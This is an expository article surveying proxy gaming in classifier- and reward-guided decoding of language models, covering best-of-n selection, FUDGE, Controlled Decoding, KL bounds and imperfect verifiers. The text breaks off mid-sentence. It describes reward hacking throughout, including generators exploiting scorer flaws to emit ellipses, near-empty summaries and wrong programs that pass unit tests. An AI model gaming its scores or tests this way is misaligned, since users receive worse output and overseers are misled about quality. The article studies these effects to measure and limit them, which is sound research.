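# Proxy gaming when classifiers steer language model decoding

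## How a classifier steers text, and what it means to game it

Classifier-guided decoding methods control what a language model writes without retraining it. A second model, usually a smaller one, reads all or part of a text and returns a number, such as the probability that the text is polite or that a human reader would prefer it. The program that assembles the output then uses this number to choose among words, passages or whole answers. Researchers have used these methods to make translations more formal, keep text on topic, and make chatbot replies more helpful and less harmful.

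With any of these methods, a text can score well while lacking the property the designer wants, because the score is only a proxy for that property. A procedure that searches for high scores will find such texts more often than chance would, and this is called proxy gaming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists related names for it (reward gaming, specification gaming, reward overoptimisation) and traces it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

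### Three places for a scorer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the prefix, which is the part of the answer written so far. Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. In its simplest form it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a complete answer $y$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

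$$\pi_0(y) = \prod_t \pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, the one that the designer wants to steer and whose weights stay as they are.

Suppose a designer wants film reviews that praise the film, and has a sentiment classifier that returns a number between 0 and 1. The classifier is the scorer, its number is the proxy score, and praise is the intended property. The designer could let the base model write several complete reviews and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. The scorer could also act earlier, on blocks of text. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for positive sentiment in which the base model proposes four continuations of four tokens each, the program keeps the most positive one, and the process repeats from there. In mathematics, a natural block is one step of the solution.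 The scorer can also act on single tokens, raising the probability of candidates that make praise more likely and lowering the others before one is drawn.

A terminal reward is a single score for the finished review, while a running discriminator scores the prefix at every token, block or step. The running discriminator therefore has to score reviews that have no verdict yet. "The first hour is a slog" can open a negative review, or a positive one that praises the second hour. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) addresses this by training its classifier on prefixes, each labelled with the property of the whole text it came from. The classifier thus estimates whether the finished text will have the property, whereas earlier methods of this type looked at whether the text so far has it. One sample steered towards the topic of space mentions a "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list of space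 words, but it led easily to "Earth", which was. Such a scorer approximates what reinforcement learning calls a value function, which is the terminal reward expected if the base model finishes the text from that prefix.

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, similarly distinguishes outcome reward models, which judge a whole output, from process reward models, which judge the intermediate steps.

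### The goal and its exact solution

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that if the only goal is to raise the score, the best possible system puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Every request for a film review would get the same review. This happens even when the score captures human preferences perfectly, so it is a separate problem from gaming.

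The usual cure is to ask for a high score and closeness to the base model at once. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

To calculate this quantity, we draw texts from the steered system $\pi$, find how many times more probable steering has made each one, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero only if the steered system and the base model have identical distributions, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A system that always returned one text, to which the base model gives probability 1/10, would be log 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the base model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives roughly 6 nats for picking the best of 1,000 answers and roughly 10 nats for picking the best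 of 60,000.

The divergence also limits what steering can achieve. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ across the base model's answers, then no method that stays within $K$ nats of the base model can raise average quality by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its scorer, so two nats allow a gain of at most two standard deviations. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove this bound for a simplified model of answer selection in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. But the KL divergence measures only distance, not direction. Gao and colleagues point out that a system can drift many nats without changing score or quality, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. They advise against using the KL divergence to compare how hard two different methods have optimised.

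With $s(y)$ for the proxy score and $\lambda$ for the steering strength, the goal is to find the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[s(y)] - \frac{1}{\lambda} D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

and the answer is

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda s(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{\lambda s(y')}$$

The distribution $\pi_\lambda$ gives each text the base model's probability times the exponential of strength times score, divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that this distribution maximizes the goal. Multiplying the goal by $\lambda$ and substituting the definition of $\pi_\lambda$ gives $\log Z - D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$.

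To illustrate the formula with an invented example, suppose 60% of the base model's film reviews are lukewarm and score 0.2, 30% are sincere praise and score 0.7, and 10% are sarcastic pans full of praise words, which the classifier wrongly scores at 0.9.

| Steering strength λ | Average proxy score | Sincere praise | Sarcastic pans | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 30% | 10% | 0 |
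| 2 | 0.58 | 45% | 22% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 29% | 71% | 1.36 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 5% | 95% | 2.04 |

The bottom row is the exact optimum for the score as given, not the result of a mathematical error. Its divergence of 2 nats is also far less than the 6 nats of a best-of-1,000 search.

With real text nobody can draw from $\pi_\lambda$ exactly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different texts of 100 tokens. Sampling one token at a time does not avoid the problem, because the exact probability of the next token requires a sum over all continuations of the prefix, and their number grows exponentially with the remaining length (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*). One could instead let the base model write freely and discard whatever lacks the property. This is correct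 in principle, but Yang and Klein note that it can be very wasteful. They asked a base model for second lines to Shakespeare's closing couplets, with the right metre, a rhyme and a sentence ending, and its success rate across 154 couplets was zero.

So every practical method approximates the target. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a system can fail because its designer specified the wrong target or because it approximates the right target badly. They treat fine-tuning and decoding as two ways of approximating the same $\pi_\lambda$. Proxy gaming is a fault in the target, so a better approximation does not remove it.

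### Error, gaming and overoptimisation

Any scorer makes mistakes. In the invented case, the classifier misreads sarcasm at every steering strength, including zero, where the mistake does no harm because the scores don't affect the text. Such errors depend only on the scorer, and a designer can measure them on text that nobody has selected. A search for high scores can exploit an error only when the scorer rates bad text too highly. When the scorer rejects good text, the search misses that text but gains nothing from the error. The rule-based checker in the couplet experiment made this second kind of error, passing only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines because its rules for metre and rhyme were narrow.

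Selection turns error into gaming. Khalaf and colleagues compare it with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who most overestimated the item. The text with the highest score tends likewise to be one whose score is too generous. If the errors are pure chance, the damage is limited. Gao and colleagues work out the case where the proxy score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $N$. When both follow bell curves, a text whose score lies some distance above average is better than average by only a fraction of that distance, namely

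$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(N)}$$

When the noise in the score is as large as the real variation in quality, only half of the apparent gain is real, but harder selection still yields better text.

Yet when Gao and colleagues ran the experiment, true quality rose and then fell. Independent noise of that kind cannot produce a fall, so the fall must have had another cause. Overoptimisation is this later stage, in which the intended property declines while the proxy score still climbs. In the table, it begins somewhere between strengths 2 and 10. Gaming begins earlier. At strength 2 the share of sarcastic pans has already more than doubled, but sincere praise is growing too, so a designer might accept the trade-off.

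Papers use these terms differently. Aouad and colleagues define overoptimisation much as above, while Khalaf and colleagues call the same decline inference-time reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues also prove that for best-of-n and some related methods, under certain regularity conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as the strength increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their title for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, because the theorem allows quality to rise throughout.

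The word "true" needs care in such experiments, because the labels come from a model rather than from people. Gao and colleagues could not afford as many human judgements as they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and trained scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its labels. Aouad and colleagues did the same with a 70-billion-parameter model. Such experiments capture the gap between a scorer and its source of labels, but they miss the further gap between the labels and what people want, which arises, for example, when annotators choose answers that merely look right.

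### Where wrongly high scores come from

If chance errors do not explain a fall in quality, systematic errors might. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest catalogue of these. It used reinforcement learning to train small specialised models against learned scorers, so its evidence is about training, but the faults it describes are in the scorers. Its controlled tests used Sudoku. The model receives the first part of a grid and must complete it, the scorer estimates whether the result is valid, and a simple rule checks whether it actually is.

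Mislabelled examples are one cause of proxy gaming. The researchers built a training set of a million grids and added 500 invalid ones marked as valid. All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other grid in the set did. The scorer reached 99.3% accuracy on test data, but it also rated all of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 as valid. After training against this scorer, the generator ended around 85% of its grids in 7 and averaged a reward above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. For a plain generator without the scorer, 74.7% were valid.

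Those 500 labels were only 0.05% of the data, but they were so destructive because they followed a pattern. Scattered errors do far less harm. Aouad and colleagues drew noisy preference labels at random, so that 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, and the best achievable gain still grew with the amount of data along nearly the same curve as with noiseless labels. Random flips of this kind fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, and the scorer doesn't learn a shortcut from them.

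Correct labels can also mislead when an irrelevant feature happens to accompany quality. Pang and colleagues trained a scorer on translations in which experts had marked the errors. The experts had found no fault with 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), and the scorer learned to reward them. When a translator was trained with this scorer, the share of its translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. Its BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human reference translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before this training. In another run the favoured token was "conduct", and the translator wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". The researchers suspect that suppressing one token would only lead to another taking its place, perhaps one that is harder to spot.

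The remaining cause is text unlike anything in the scorer's training data. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser against a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to its source articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's data had seven tokens, but more than 90% of the summaries the summariser produced had two or fewer. A nearly empty summary is, in a sense, faithful to any article because it says almost nothing. In a Sudoku version, a scorer trained only on grids ending in 1 wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, and 659 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits.

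Gao and colleagues expect this last cause to be mainly responsible for the falls in quality they measured, though they infer this and do not test it. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a scorer may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit, and selection then pushes answers past the point where length helps. Four years later, Wang and colleagues likewise argue that strong optimisation produces kinds of output that the scorer's training data barely covered, and that superficial features dominate the score for such output.

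In the three Sudoku experiments, the scorer's accuracy on ordinary test data was 99.3%, 99.9% and 96.5%. That data was the same kind of text the scorer was built on. Steering produces different text, selected partly because the scorer scores it wrongly.

### Gaming when the weights do not change

Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights, so rewarded habits can build up over training. Once the translator's ellipses earned reward, the next round of samples contained more of them, and the habit grew. Steering during decoding leaves the weights unchanged, so each request starts from the same base model, and a designer who switches the scorer off gets the base model back. Selection among finished answers is more limited still, because it can only return text that the base model wrote unaided.

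That restraint weakens as the number of samples grows. Suppose a base model ends one answer in a thousand with some meaningless pattern that the scorer rates above everything else. (In the first Sudoku experiment, 0.1% of the correct reference completions ended in 7.) The best of 10 answers will have the pattern about 1% of the time, and the best of 1,000 will have it 63% of the time, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Steering at each token restrains the output even less, because many small adjustments can add up to a text that the base model would almost never write without steering.

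Measurements show that a proxy can be gamed even when the model's weights are frozen. Gao and colleagues found that true quality rose and then fell under best-of-n as well as under reinforcement learning. When they plotted true quality against proxy score, the two methods looked broadly similar, although reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy score and true quality and reached a higher peak. The problem also arises in practice in machine translation. Minimum Bayes risk decoding generates many candidate translations and keeps the one that agrees best with the others according to an automatic quality metric. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) treats the resulting bias as reward hacking, because the metric score improves but quality may not. It cites evidence that automatic metrics favour systems that used the same metric to choose their output.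 It also cites studies in which human raters preferred translations chosen this way to those from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step.

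## Scoring finished answers and picking the best

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a terminal reward. It draws $n$ complete answers independently, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It needs only repeated samples from the base model, not access to its probabilities. The parameter $n$ controls the steering strength, and at $n = 1$ the scorer has no influence. The draws have to be random, since greedy decoding would produce the same answer $n$ times.

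Computation grows in proportion to $n$, because the base model writes $n$ answers and the scorer scores each one. Waiting time can grow much less, because the answers don't depend on each other. With enough hardware, the model can generate them in parallel, and the wait is the time for the longest answer plus the scoring. But the user can't watch the answer appear word by word, because the program can't choose an answer until all of them have been scored.

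A designer can save computation by drawing answers in sequence and stopping early, though hard prompts then take longer. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that scores two answers with a verifier and draws more only if the verifier rates both as wrong. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, this reached 77% accuracy with a 32-billion-parameter generator and used 75% of the tokens that a majority vote needed. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) simulated a rule that stops at the first program to pass its tests. On competitive programming tasks, the rule came within about 0.2 percentage points of a fixed plan's success rate while using 5 to 25% less computation.

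### How far the output can drift

Picking the best of $n$ answers moves the output away from the base model by a limited amount:

$$D(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here $\pi_n$ is the distribution of the answers that best-of-n returns. The expression follows from giving each possible answer a rank $u$, the share of the base model's output that scores below it. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ draws has rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, so selection makes an answer of that rank $nu^{n-1}$ times as probable as it was under the base model. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers, which is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, where $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$.

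The bound is 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 1.4 nats for $n = 10$ and 3.6 nats for $n = 100$. Each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples, so large drifts take a lot of compute.

For years, researchers including Gao and colleagues treated this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good output every time, so the divergence from the base model never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The derivation above fails here because it assumes that each answer takes up a negligible share of the ranking.

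If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. It is therefore nearly exact for long free text and moderate $n$, but badly wrong for a yes-or-no question. The figure of 10 nats for the best of 60,000 may also be too high for prompts with very short answers, because many of the samples will be identical.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the chosen answer outscores a fresh draw from the base model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 80% for $n = 4$, 91% for $n = 10$ and 99% for $n = 100$. Wins are measured with the same scorer that was used to pick the answer, so a high win rate is no evidence that the intended property has improved.

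### The winner's curse

The winner's curse, the tendency of the top-scoring answer to be overrated, grows with the number of answers, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one whose score is much too high. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among 4 answers, the highest score averages 1.46 and the true quality of that answer averages 0.73. Among 100 answers, the averages are 3.55 and 1.77. With the same scorer, the overestimate more than doubles, but so does the true quality, so the only harm in this case is that a designer who trusts the scores will expect better answers than the system delivers.

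The damage comes when errors gather at the top of the score range. Take an invented scorer that one answer in 100 fools completely. Such an answer gets the top score of 1 and is worthless. For the other 99%, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score equals the quality exactly. If even one fooling answer is among the $n$ draws, it wins. Otherwise the best honest answer wins, and its quality averages $n/(n+1)$. The expected quality is therefore

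$$0.99^n \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that a fooling answer wins | Average proxy score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.996 | 0.36 |

Quality peaks at 0.82 for both $n = 9$ and $n = 10$, and by $n = 100$ it is worse than with no selection. The proxy score rises throughout, so a designer who watched only that score would conclude that 100 samples were better than 10.

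If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers fools the scorer, going from $n$ to $n+1$ answers helps only while $\varepsilon(n+1)^2 < 1$. With one fooling answer in 10,000, quality peaks at 0.98, when $n$ is 99 or 100. Making the scorer a hundred times harder to fool raises the best $n$ only tenfold. Real scorers are more complicated than this one, and the rate of fooling answers surely differs from prompt to prompt, so the best $n$ for a real system has to be measured.

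### Two early measurements

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI encountered this problem in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 of the problems and had each model write 100 solutions to every training problem. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They labeled solutions by the final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as correct.

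On the test problems, the system drew 100 solutions and submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with this selection slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain comparable to a thirtyfold increase in size. The smaller model's accuracy rose with the number of solutions drawn, up to 400 per problem, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the larger search found "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", though they did not examine the selected solutions to check.

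They also tried a partial remedy, a majority vote on the final answer among the top-rated solutions. The vote worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. Voting weakens the winner's curse because a wrong answer with one unusually high score can't win unless it recurs among the other top-rated solutions.

One version of the verifier learned to predict correctness only at the end of a solution, and another learned to predict it after every token. The end-only version learned faster but soon overfitted, and the token-by-token version eventually ranked finished solutions better. Dropout, a standard method of reducing overfitting by randomly disabling parts of a network during training, brought the end-only version to a similar level. A scorer can therefore learn from unfinished text even if the system uses it only on finished answers.

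A year later Gao and colleagues turned the rise and fall into a curve. Their large reward model, which stood in for human judges, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, and they trained the scorers on 90,000 of these pairs. The main base model had 1.2 billion parameters. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, computed from the formula above, and let the base model's average true score be zero. For best-of-n, the average true score followed

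$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the improvement wears off. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at 2 nats (about the best of 20 answers), it would return to the base model's level at 8 nats (about the best of 8,000). The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

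Both coefficients changed smoothly as the scorer grew, and $\beta$ fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons as training data, scorers of every size did barely better than chance. Above that, more data gave better answers, but the relationship fit no clean formula, and Aouad and colleagues still noted this gap in 2026. A larger base model of 6 billion parameters started from better answers and gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. This comparison covered only two base model sizes, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

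Curves for single prompts are much less smooth than the averaged curves. One riddle in the experiment asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a small 12-million-parameter scorer ranked "A sponge", the correct answer, highest. Among 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but its true score from the large reward model was −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The large reward model scored this answer at 0.55, above the sponge's 0.48. The "true" score in these curves is therefore also a proxy, and a strange answer can score well on it.

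For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Since $\log d$ grows more slowly than $d$, quality rises and falls more gradually per nat under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods diverge from the base model. Best-of-n stays close to it, with divergence growing only as the logarithm of $n$. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model produced by the previous step, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that divergence has little to do with the score, so the gentler curve doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer. When quality is plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods look broadly alike.

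The exact shapes of these curves are less certain than the rise and fall itself. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot hold for very small changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that fine-tune on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of true quality. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, had about the same error.

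### Imperfect verifiers: plateau or fall

Later work has mostly moved to tasks with checkable answers, where researchers can count how often the samples include a right answer and how often the system picks it. These two rates can differ widely. Iyengar reports that 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct included a correct answer to 98% of 128 competition mathematics problems, while a majority vote over the samples was right on about 43%.

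Whether more samples lead to a plateau or a fall depends partly on how candidates are judged. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate separately. Unit tests, the usual example of verification, run a program on test inputs and check the outputs. A wrong program can pass if none of those inputs triggers its bug.

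For verification, Iyengar derives the success rate exactly. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, $\tau$ the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An answer then passes with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. If the system submits a random accepted answer, its chance of success after $n$ draws is

$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^n\right)$$

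The part in brackets is the chance that at least one answer passes, and it approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are right, which does not depend on $n$. With $p = 0.3$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the success rate is 27% for one draw and 69% for five, and it never exceeds 79%. An oracle such as a proof checker has $f = 0$, so it has no such ceiling. If it wrongly rejects a proof, the only consequence is another draw.

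On a given task this curve flattens and never turns down. A ranking scorer can do worse or better, because as $n$ grows its success rate approaches the share of right answers at the very top of the score range. In the invented example that share is zero. Iyengar compared the two approaches on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On a set of mathematics problems, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models was right 86 to 93% of the time, against about 81% for accept-or-reject judging. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same method was right about 43% of the time, against 46 to 49% for a single judge's verdict.

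Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when a ranking scorer makes things worse. They treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Say that right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely scattered scores, and that both follow bell curves. For small $n$ the averages decide the contest and accuracy rises. For large $n$ the scatter decides it, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. The top wrong score catches up with the top right score near

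$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the scores of correct ($c$) and wrong ($w$) answers. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, an average lead of 1 point lasts until about 7 samples, and a lead of 2 points until about 3,000.

The scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right ones, so the noise depends on quality. This explains a fall that independent noise could not. The same theory allows the other three patterns in the theorem of Khalaf and colleagues. Even steady improvement is slower than with a perfect scorer, because the chance of failure shrinks as a power of $n$ rather than exponentially.

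Yano and colleagues tested six highly ranked reward models on 2,878 combinations of problem and generator, with 10,000 answers for each. Right answers scored higher on average, and for most of the reward models the scores of wrong answers varied more. Accuracy fell at large $n$ in some combinations, so the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw in 2021 is not limited to early verifiers. But the generators, such as Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B, are old, and a newer one could have a different distribution of scores for right and wrong answers.

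Even when accuracy only plateaus, more attempts can do more harm than good if wrong answers have consequences. Stroebl and colleagues let models write programs until one passed the tests of HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, and then ran the passing programs on a much larger hidden test suite. They gave each correct program 1 point and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one, which they varied from 0 to 8 points. With no penalty, more attempts could only help. With a realistic penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for a weak model and a high penalty it could be zero. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard tasks a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

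They also found that weaker models have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass. Iyengar instead measures the share of wrong programs that pass, and finds that it is higher for stronger models, at 31% for GPT-4o against 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two papers measure different things, so both results can be true even though they look contradictory. The first measure is the relevant one for a user who receives a passing program. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, about 15% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's.

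Adding judges does not reliably help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data from eight language models acting as judges, a third of 11,015 wrong mathematics answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and barely changed final accuracy. On the science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine verdicts raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidate answers.

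### What a terminal reward can reach

The advantage of a terminal reward is that the scorer evaluates the complete answer. It can take into account the last sentence of a film review, where the writer takes back the praise, and it can run a program that would not run half-written. But it can only choose among the answers that the base model produces. If the model writes a good answer with probability $p$, then $n$ draws include at least one with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. When $p$ is one in a thousand, a 95% chance of a good answer takes about 3,000 draws. The unaided model never succeeded at Yang and Klein's Shakespeare couplets, so even a perfect scorer would have had no successful couplet to choose.

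Average success rates don't show this limit. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27% of the competition mathematics problems per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar reports that the actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second base model helps less than expected, because models tend to fail on the same problems. When half the samples came from Gemma-7B, the gain was 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 5 if the two models' failures had been independent.

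A better scorer cannot make up for good answers that the generator never produces. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses how a sampling method's shortfall depends jointly on the generator's coverage and on how often the verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers. Cobbe and colleagues got much better results from a large generator with a small verifier than from a small generator with a large verifier. They also found that long fine-tuning can narrow the range of answers a generator produces. Its single guesses kept improving over many passes through the training data, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then dropped sharply.

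Best-of-n also accepts or discards each answer whole. If the base model writes nine good sentences and a bad tenth, the program can't keep the nine and regenerate only the ending. Scoring during generation makes this possible, but the scorer then has to rate unfinished text.

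## Scoring unfinished text at every token

A score for unfinished text can measure either how good the prefix is as it stands or how good the finished text is likely to be. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the text so far is "Cheating on an exam". The base model gives "requires" a slightly higher probability than "is" as the next word. Neither word makes the unfinished text harmful, but "requires" could begin a set of instructions, while "is" led in the example to a warning that cheating is unethical and can get you expelled.

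It is enough to judge the prefix alone when later text cannot repair a fault. For example, a program can enforce a ban on certain words by checking every candidate against a list. Yang and Klein call such rules "prefix-checkable" and cite Hafez, a poetry system that enforces metre and rhyme this way. Most properties, including topic and formality, cannot be checked like this. Looking ahead can help even with rhyme. When one line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable, Yang and Klein's steered model wrote "pretty" after the seventh, so that "clear" fell in the right place. Process reward models involve the same choice between judging a step and predicting where it leads.

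### The value of a prefix

A value function answers the question about the finished text. With $s(y)$ for the terminal reward and $y_{\le t}$ for a prefix of $t$ tokens, it is

$$V(y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[s(y) \mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

To estimate this number, let the base model finish the text many times from the same prefix, score each finished text and average the scores. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is the probability of success. The value of a prefix is also the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

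$$V(y_{\le t}) = \sum_z \pi_0(z \mid y_{\le t})\, V(y_{\le t}, z)$$

In an invented example, the first token is either A or B. The base model chooses A with probability 0.8, and 10% of texts that begin with A succeed. It chooses B with probability 0.2, and 60% of texts that begin with B succeed. Before the first token, the value is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, which is the success rate without steering.

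Suppose the designer wants only the successful texts. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each next token among them:

$$\pi_0(z \mid y_{\le t}, \text{success}) = \pi_0(z \mid y_{\le t}) \, \frac{V(y_{\le t}, z)}{V(y_{\le t})}$$

In 8% of its outputs, the base model starts with A and succeeds, and in 12% it starts with B and succeeds. B therefore accounts for 60% of the successes, so exact conditioning raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.6. If the program steers only this token and the base model writes the rest, the success rate is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 40%.

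If the program applies the rule at every token, the success rate is 100%. The fractions multiply along the text, and each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the probability of a finished text is its base probability times $s(y)/V(\text{start})$. This probability is zero for every failure. Successes have the same distribution as if the designer drew whole texts and discarded the failures, but the program doesn't generate any drafts that must be discarded.

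Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE, uses this rule but replaces the exact value with a small classifier's estimate. It multiplies the base model's probability for each token by that estimate and rescales the products to sum to one. To save computation, it considers only the base model's 200 most probable tokens. For the Shakespeare couplets, Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending and added their log-probabilities. Adding them is correct only if the three properties are independent given the prefix.

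The predictors were trained on 10 million samples of the base model's text, which contained essentially no correct couplets. Even so, 44% of the steered lines passed the rule-based checker, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none without steering. An automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44. Yang and Klein attribute the failures to the classifier being only approximate and to the limit of 200 candidates. The failures do not come from a gap between proxy and goal, because the same checker defined the goal and counted the successes.

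### Steering with adjustable strength

Bayes' rule has no strength setting. Yang and Klein note that a designer could multiply the classifier's output by a constant, but the result would no longer follow from the rule. Mudgal and colleagues build the strength into the goal instead. At each token, their method, Controlled Decoding, maximises $\lambda$ times the expected value after that token, minus the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered choice of token. This is the trade-off between score and closeness from the start, applied to one token rather than a whole text, and its solution has the same form:

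$$\pi(z \mid y_{\le t}) \propto \pi_0(z \mid y_{\le t})\, e^{\lambda V(y_{\le t}, z)}$$

The program can calculate this exactly, because it only has to sum over the vocabulary. But the result differs from the distribution $\pi_\lambda$, which tilts whole texts by their scores. Under $\pi_\lambda$, the next token has probability

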